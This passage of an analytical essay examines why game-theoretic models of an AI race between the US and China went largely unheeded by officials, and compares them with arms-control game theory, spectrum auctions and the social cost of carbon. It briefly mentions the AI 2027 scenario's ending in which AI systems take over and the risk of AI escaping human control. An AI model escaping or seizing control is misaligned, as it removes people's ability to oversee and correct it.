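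Superintelligence Strategy was better placed to reach officials because of its form and who wrote it. Its term "mutual assured AI malfunction" deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, a theory that nearly all the officials in the 2011 survey of policymakers knew. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper, had chaired an American government commission on AI and national security. The paper also recommends steps for governments, such as stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see into them.

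Laye thought policymakers should take the doctrine seriously as a basis for future agreements, though he found the Cold War analogy antiquated and speculative. There is no public evidence that any government has adopted the doctrine.

### A war game about the race

War games let people act out a race instead of reading an analysis of one. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The game grew out of a role-playing exercise that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. The Oxford researchers worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had also published the Armstrong model.

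There are usually four teams, two states and two companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research effort. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others are doing, and can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens and tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but under some conditions everybody loses. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

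Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. The games were for these groups:

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
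| Student groups | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Others | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |

None of the groups is listed as a government body, although officials may have played in the three games marked "other" or as guests elsewhere. The figures also leave out games played from 2023 onwards with a revised version. In March 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that he would like to show it to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, which suggests that few of them had played it.

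The facilitators saw some of what the race models predict. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, which they usually did only when governments stepped in, for example by taking over companies or partnering with them.

They also saw things that most race models leave out. Teams stole one another's AI models and research secrets in nearly every game. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. The losing side often used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system, and the facilitators became much more worried about war. American elections disrupted long-term plans. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

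These findings are not independent evidence about a real race, because the three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions, and then reported their own impressions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players who came to learn about AI risk may also have expected a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The game is better suited to teaching, which was its main purpose, and a player who has lied to a rival about safety may remember that experience longer than a formula. But each game reaches about ten people and takes half a day.

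### A story the vice president read

A written scenario can reach far more people. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells the story of an American AI company and its Chinese rival over the following few years. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and the AI systems eventually take over, and one in which the Americans slow down to regain control. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the scenario predicts a race between the United States and China but does not endorse one.

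*AI 2027* is the paper with the best evidence that a senior official read it. In May 2025 Vice President Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo about it, that he had read the paper. He also worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance had read a vivid account of how a race could end in catastrophe and still doubted that his country could safely stop. One remark in an interview can't show how much the scenario affected him, but it does show that getting a warning to a senior official doesn't ensure that he will act on it. The race modellers had not got their warnings to senior officials.

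### The case for winning

Vance's worry suggests a political reason the models had little influence. Most modellers recommended restraint, while leading American politicians of both parties wanted to beat China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to win was to out-innovate China and not burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went furthest, saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

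The case for racing is a serious one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject it, reconstruct it from four assumptions:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everybody else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and an authoritarian state might use it to entrench its rule across the world.
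- Other countries are racing already, or probably will.

Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make such systems safe, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. If all this is right, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The Oxford model partly supports this reasoning. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe is in effect setting enmity at 1. In the example with two teams, µ at 1 and no information, both teams choose a safety level of one half. If one team instead takes every precaution while the other stays at one half, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5% and its payoff from 0.25 to 0.125, but the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%.

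Armstrong and colleagues advise both teams together to be careful, but an official works for only one of them. Their recommendations to lower enmity or merge projects would suit someone in charge of the whole race, and no such person exists. An American official who holds back alone takes on nearly all the disadvantage and gets little safety in return.

### The critics' answer

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, reject the idea of an AI race. They argue that AI has no finish line because both countries will keep accumulating military capabilities, and that a lead is worth little when knowledge leaks so quickly. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. A leader that moves faster may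 also speed up its rivals. They accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, but those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

They also think that talk of a race can create one. Each government treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more, and the extra spending looks like proof that the race was real. Askell and colleagues similarly worried that describing companies as purely profit-seeking could make them so.

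The criticism also applies to many race models, including the Oxford model, which has a single finish line and a single winner. If there is no such line, the modellers and the politicians have made the same mistake, though they drew different advice from it. Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest if AI systems become able to improve themselves, since a small lead might then grow quickly. They reply that returns usually diminish and that shortages of hardware and electricity would let rivals catch up, but nobody can yet check this prediction.

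Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of the assumptions behind racing but argue that it would still be against a country's interests. They think it raises several distinct risks of catastrophe, including AI systems that escape human control, misuse by whoever controls them, and a war to prevent a rival from winning the race. These risks rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the others. They concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but think this certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. To an official like Vance, who doubts that China would stop, this would be the weakest part of their argument.

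### Whether a better model would have been heard

The political explanation fits the United States in 2025 and 2026 well, but it fits earlier years less well, because the Biden administration imposed safety reporting and the European Union wrote safety duties for AI developers into law. Officials in both places had good reason to welcome a mathematical argument that competition erodes safety, yet no document links these rules to a race model.

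The models' message alone probably doesn't explain why officials ignored them, because the models also contain results that supporters of racing could have used. In the Oxford model with public information, for instance, a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions. A politician could have cited this as proof that America should get far enough ahead to be careful, but none of the politicians quoted above did.

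Companies that stood to gain from lighter rules paid to promote the argument for winning the AI race. Technology lobbyists used it to support a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and advertisements for the ban warned against letting China get the upper hand. Game-theoretic models that favoured restraint had no such advocates, because no industry stood to gain from them in the same way.

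A better model might still have helped officials who had not made up their minds. Hegseth's remark compares the size of two risks, and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the choice between racing and pausing depends on roughly that comparison. He can use a model to work out how large the danger from unsafe AI would have to be before he should change his mind, but not how large it is. Vance's objection was about trust. An official who shares his doubt needs a way to find out whether China has paused, which is a problem for inspectors and chip engineers more than for game theorists.

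## When governments have used formal models

AI race models may have had little influence simply because governments rarely use game theory. Three cases help test this: arms control research funded by the US government in the 1960s, the radio frequency auctions it began in 1994, and the climate-economy models behind its official estimate of the cost of carbon emissions. These cases are not a random sample, since the auctions are probably game theory's best-known success in government. The climate models are economic projections rather than games.

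### Game theorists and the disarmament talks

In the mid-1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating disarmament in Geneva, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired a group of game theorists. They included Robert Aumann, John Harsanyi, Reinhard Selten and Gerard Debreu, who all later won the Nobel prize in economics. Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns worked for the agency on gradual disarmament, where neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth to it. They modeled the talks as a repeated game of incomplete information, in which the same players meet many times and learn about each other only through their actions.

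Suppose, for example, that the Americans care about only one of two weapons, missiles or bombers, and the Soviets don't know which. In each round the Americans press for a concession on one weapon, and the Soviets give way on one. The Americans score a point if both sides pick the weapon the Americans care about, and the Soviets never see the score. If the Americans always press on that weapon, the Soviets soon work out which it is and give way only on the other, so the Americans stop scoring. If the Americans toss a coin each time, the Soviets learn nothing, and the Americans score in one round out of four on average. In this example, the Americans do best by ignoring what they know. In general, a negotiator who meets the same opponent repeatedly can use a secret only to the extent that he is willing to reveal it.

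O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, called the early applications to arms control "mathematically auspicious, but too abstract to influence mainstream political analysis". Political scientists returned to the approach only in the late 1980s, and the reports were hard to obtain until a publisher collected them in 1995. The reports founded a branch of game theory, but no known treaty or negotiating position came out of them. Neglect by officials cannot fully explain this, because the agency had money, an ongoing negotiation and some of the best theorists in the world. The theory explained how secrets leak, but it did not indicate which proposal to make in Geneva.

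### Whether game theory shaped nuclear strategy

O'Neill calls it a myth that game theory influenced Cold War policy through the strategists who worked out nuclear deterrence. Many writers believe it did, and the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz suggested that game theory became the "operational codebook" of the Kennedy administration. But O'Neill found only about two serious attempts to model international strategy as a game from before the late 1960s, and by then strategists had already settled the main doctrines. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank known for nuclear strategy, estimated that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelves, and that the pages discussing ideas from game theory "could be counted on one hand".

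Some of the work remembered as game theory was a different kind of calculation. When Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg wrote about deterrence and threats, they assumed probabilities for what the adversary would do and looked for the best response, whereas a game theorist would deduce the adversary's behaviour from the adversary's payoffs. Even the matrix for Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, came from a peace activist, Anatol Rapoport, in 1965.

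O'Neill had a reason to reject the myth, because he thought it put people off game theory by suggesting that strategists had tried and abandoned it. He also set a strict standard, counting a work as a game model only if it stated its assumptions precisely and derived each side's best strategy. Surveys confirm that Schelling's ideas reached officials, but the ideas arrived mostly as prose. Schelling (1980) regretted that journals for policymakers made little explicit use of even the most elementary theory.

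Military planners were readier to use mathematics for tactics, and according to O'Neill, the early applications at RAND concerned tactics, not grand strategy. MacKenzie finds in *Better Models for National Security Strategic Decision Making* that officials and commanders still rely on models for many tactical decisions but often make strategic ones without them, because the models fit the problem badly, the uncertainty is too great, or the officials don't trust the mathematics. A navy can repeatedly test one submarine search pattern against another, but nobody can run such tests on a nuclear war or a race to build superintelligence.

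### The quarrel over formal theory in security studies

Political scientists argued at length in 1999 about whether formal models deserved more attention. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, Walt (1999) granted that prominent formal work on war and peace was precise, but thought that most of it restated other people's ideas in mathematical form and that few modellers had tested their claims properly.

One of Walt's examples was a model of the balance of power by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose. In the model, a state that faces elimination can save itself by giving resources to its strongest rival until that rival holds exactly half of the world's total. The remaining states then have to unite against that rival, since any further gain would let it absorb them all. Walt pointed out that real states are notoriously reluctant to give resources to more powerful rivals, and that this mechanism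 hardly appears in the modellers' own history of European diplomacy from 1870 to 1914.

He also objected that precise assumptions often fail to produce a precise prediction, because a game can have many equilibria. The careful-or-hasty game shows the problem. Mutual care earns each company 3 a round, a company that defects earns 4 once, and mutual haste earns 1. Suppose that each round has a chance δ of being followed by another, and that each company answers a defection with permanent haste. Care then pays as long as

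3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least one third. But permanent haste is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, and when δ is high there are many others. An official who asked what would happen would get a list of possibilities.

Walt concluded that much recent formal work belonged to a "cult of irrelevance" in social science, and that policymakers could not know whether its untested arguments were valid. His criticism, made fourteen years before the Oxford report, resembles the complaint that AI race models are fragile.

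The modellers replied in the same journal. Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, compared formal models to an "accounting standard" that lets readers see how a conclusion follows from its assumptions. His example was John Mearsheimer, who claimed that five assumptions implied that states try to maximise their relative power, but admitted that other realists thought states mainly wanted to keep the existing balance. If the assumptions implied one answer, realists should not have disagreed, and a government that acted on the wrong one could make serious mistakes. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow argued that a theory must first be consistent, though consistency alone is not enough. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, said that models give "the strongest possible protection against improper argumentation".

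By Walt's count, about 40% of the formal articles in four leading journals between 1989 and 1998 contained systematic tests. Walt took this as evidence that testing was not central to formal work, but Powell thought it showed that testing was central. Powell added that some of the most influential informal works in the field had no systematic tests either.

Powell's defence is a good one for scholars, but it bears on policy only indirectly, because better theories should eventually lead to better advice. Race models meet his standard fairly well. Some reach different conclusions about a pause, and their assumptions are explicit enough for a reader to trace the difference to one of them, whether a careful country could still win. They do badly by Walt's standard, since nobody has tested them against a real AI race and the laboratory evidence is recent and mixed.

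### Selling the airwaves

Patrick Blackett, who had organised British operational research during the Second World War, argued in 1961 that if game theory had any practical value, investors and card players would already have adopted it. Telephone companies adopted it three decades later.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies in the United States, had been giving away licences by lottery, regardless of which company could make most use of them. Congress then ordered the FCC to hold auctions, though neither the commission nor the likely bidders had experience with them. According to the Golden Goose Award's *Auction Design* (2014), a profile by an American prize for research with unexpected benefits, the FCC's notice about the plan cited work by the economist Paul Milgrom. Lawyers at Pacific Bell, the telephone company serving California,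 saw his name and asked him for advice on bidding. Milgrom said he could design a far better auction, and did so with his former thesis supervisor, Robert Wilson. Another economist, Preston McAfee, independently proposed a similar design.

In the simultaneous multiple-round auction, which economists devised for the FCC, the agency offers many licences at once and takes bids in rounds. If it sold two similar licences one after the other, a bidder for the first would have to guess the price of the second. When both are on sale together, bidders switch to whichever is cheaper, so similar licences sell for similar prices.

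The format had a known weakness. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* explains that companies could bid on many licences at once but could not make one bid conditional on winning another. Suppose two neighbouring licences are worth 10 together to a company but only 3 each separately. The company bids 4 for the first, and a rival then pushes the price of the second up to 8. Adding the second licence would be worth only 7 to the company, so it stops bidding for that one and has to pay 4 for a licence worth 3.

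Milgrom told the Stanford News Service in 1994 that the FCC's auctions were the first for which anyone had used game theory to forecast how auction rules would affect outcomes, tested the forecasts in laboratory experiments, and then used the results to design federal auctions. The first sale took place that July. It lasted five days and raised $617 million for ten licences, according to *Money Out of Thin Air*, a paper on the auction. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the total since then at more than $200 billion from 107 auctions. The revenue doesn't prove that the theory was right, because a cruder auction would also have raised a great deal of money. It is harder to observe whether the licences went to the companies that could use them best.

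The FCC also had someone on staff who knew the theory. Evan Kwerel, a senior economist there, had worked on the idea of spectrum auctions since the 1980s. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers such in-house expertise crucial, because the commission needed it to seek outside advice and make sense of it. Even so, by Milgrom's dating, the economics of auctions began in the 1960s and was not put into practice until 1993–94. The Oxford race model, by comparison, is only thirteen years old.

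### A price for a tonne of carbon

When an American agency proposes a rule that cuts emissions, it usually compares the rule's costs with its benefits in dollars. To do this, it needs the social cost of carbon, which is the economic damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate it with models that calculate how much warming emissions cause, the losses from that warming, such as poor harvests and storm damage, and the present value of future losses.

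The last step depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than one today. At 1.5%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $23 today, compared with $8.50 at 2.5%, $5.20 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%. Experiments can't settle which rate is right, because the choice is partly a judgement about how much people owe later generations.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the government's estimates of the damage from emissions through four administrations. The Environmental Protection Agency began using an estimate after a 2008 federal court ruling on fuel efficiency standards. The Obama administration set up a working group of agencies to agree on common values, and the group asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to improve them. Each later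 administration changed the values.

| Source of the estimate | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama working group, 2010 | 50 | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| Trump EPA, 2019 | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% | United States only |
| Biden working group, 2021 | 89 | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| Biden EPA, 2023 | 140 to 380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |

The table shows only roughly how far the value moved, because the figures are in dollars of different years. The first Trump administration used models similar to Obama's but got very low numbers by changing the discount rate and no longer counting damage abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lower estimates played a role in several decisions to repeal or loosen earlier rules. The estimates therefore affected decisions, but each administration also chose inputs that suited its policy.

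In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group again. That May Jeffrey Clark, acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that still had to quantify emissions not to put a dollar value on them, because "the uncertainties in performing monetized impacts quantifications are too great" (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). The uncertainties he listed included future population, economic growth and the discount rate. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick 2025) gives the revoked figure as $190 per tonne.

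In February 2026, the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the EPA's analysis of the repeal with its 2024 analyses of the latest standards. The emissions estimates are nearly the same. The 2024 standards would have saved 8,225 million tonnes by 2055, and the repeal would add 8,300 million. Yet in 2024 the EPA found that the standards would bring large net benefits, and in 2026 it found that repealing them would do so in three of four scenarios. In 2026 it put no dollar value on damage to the climate or on the health effects of other pollutants.

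The missing value for the damage done by each tonne of emissions could have changed the result. At $190 a tonne, 8,300 million tonnes would do nearly $1.6 trillion of damage, turning even the most favourable scenario for the repeal, a net benefit of $920 billion, into a loss. At $8 a tonne, the damage would be about $66 billion, and that scenario would still show a large benefit. This rough calculation ignores when the emissions occur. The EPA also justified the repeal on legal grounds, arguing that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicles for the sake of the global climate, so a higher value might not have saved the standards.

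### A blank for the model to fill

| | What the models described | Who wanted the work | What officials could measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control, 1960s | Repeated bargaining between rivals with secrets | The arms control agency | Proposals, but not the value of an agreement | New mathematics, but no known policy |
| Spectrum auctions, from 1994 | Bidding under different rules | The FCC and companies planning to bid | Bids, prices and laboratory results | The auction rules |
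| Social cost of carbon, from 2008 | Damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide | Agencies writing regulations | Emissions, but not distant damage | Values in cost-benefit analyses until 2025 |
| AI race models, from 2013 | Rivals who trade safety for speed | Mostly the researchers themselves | Compute, but not enmity or the risk of disaster | No documented decision |

The arms control agency's experience shows that having a government client was not enough for models to influence policy. The FCC and the EPA each had to complete a document that required something a model could provide. The law required the FCC to hold auctions, and it could not hold one without rules. An agency comparing costs with benefits needs a value for the damage from carbon emissions, because leaving it out in effect treats the damage as zero.

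AI policy also needed specific numbers, such as the thresholds in the American executive order and the EU AI Act, but officials chose round numbers of computing operations. No rule required anyone to estimate how much a race increases the danger or to choose between procedures for slowing one down. Race models addressed these questions, but officials had no deadline for answering them.

The FCC could also see within days whether an auction had worked, and it could correct the rules before the next sale. Agencies used estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon even though nobody will be able to check them for decades, so officials are willing to use a model they cannot check. But the auction format lasted while the carbon value changed with each administration, perhaps because no president could point to a failed auction or argue that the right answer depended on his opinion of the future.

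### What the comparison does to the measurement explanation

The use of the social cost of carbon is strong evidence against the idea that officials passed over the race models because their inputs couldn't be measured. Agencies used its official values for about seventeen years, although the discount rate behind them is as much a matter of judgement as enmity is in the race models. The EPA also accepted uncertainty in the 2026 repeal. Future oil prices are very uncertain, but it ran several scenarios instead of leaving fuel costs out. The EPA could reply that oil has a long price history, whereas nobody has observed the damage from several degrees of warming.

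The explanation is still partly right. Unsettled inputs seem to make a model easy to discard once a government dislikes its results, but not to stop a government that needs the model from using it. Clark cited uncertainty to justify dropping the number, but the first Trump administration had faced the same uncertainties in 2017 and had kept the models, with different inputs. Opposing administrations could also agree to within 1% on how many tonnes were at stake, which gave the climate models one firm foundation that the race models lack.

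The auctions suggest another way round the problem. The FCC did not know what any licence was worth to any company, and the designers didn't need to tell it, because an auction is designed to make companies reveal those values by bidding. A model that helps to design a procedure can therefore leave the participants to supply the quantity that is hardest to estimate. Some proposals from race modellers have this form, including Tan's bond and the outside evaluators whom Fudenberg and Koh recommend. A government could test such rules on paid players before imposing them on companies, as the auction designers did. These trials would be less reassuring, because a flawed auction costs money but the FCC can hold another one, while the rules for an AI race might have to work the first time.
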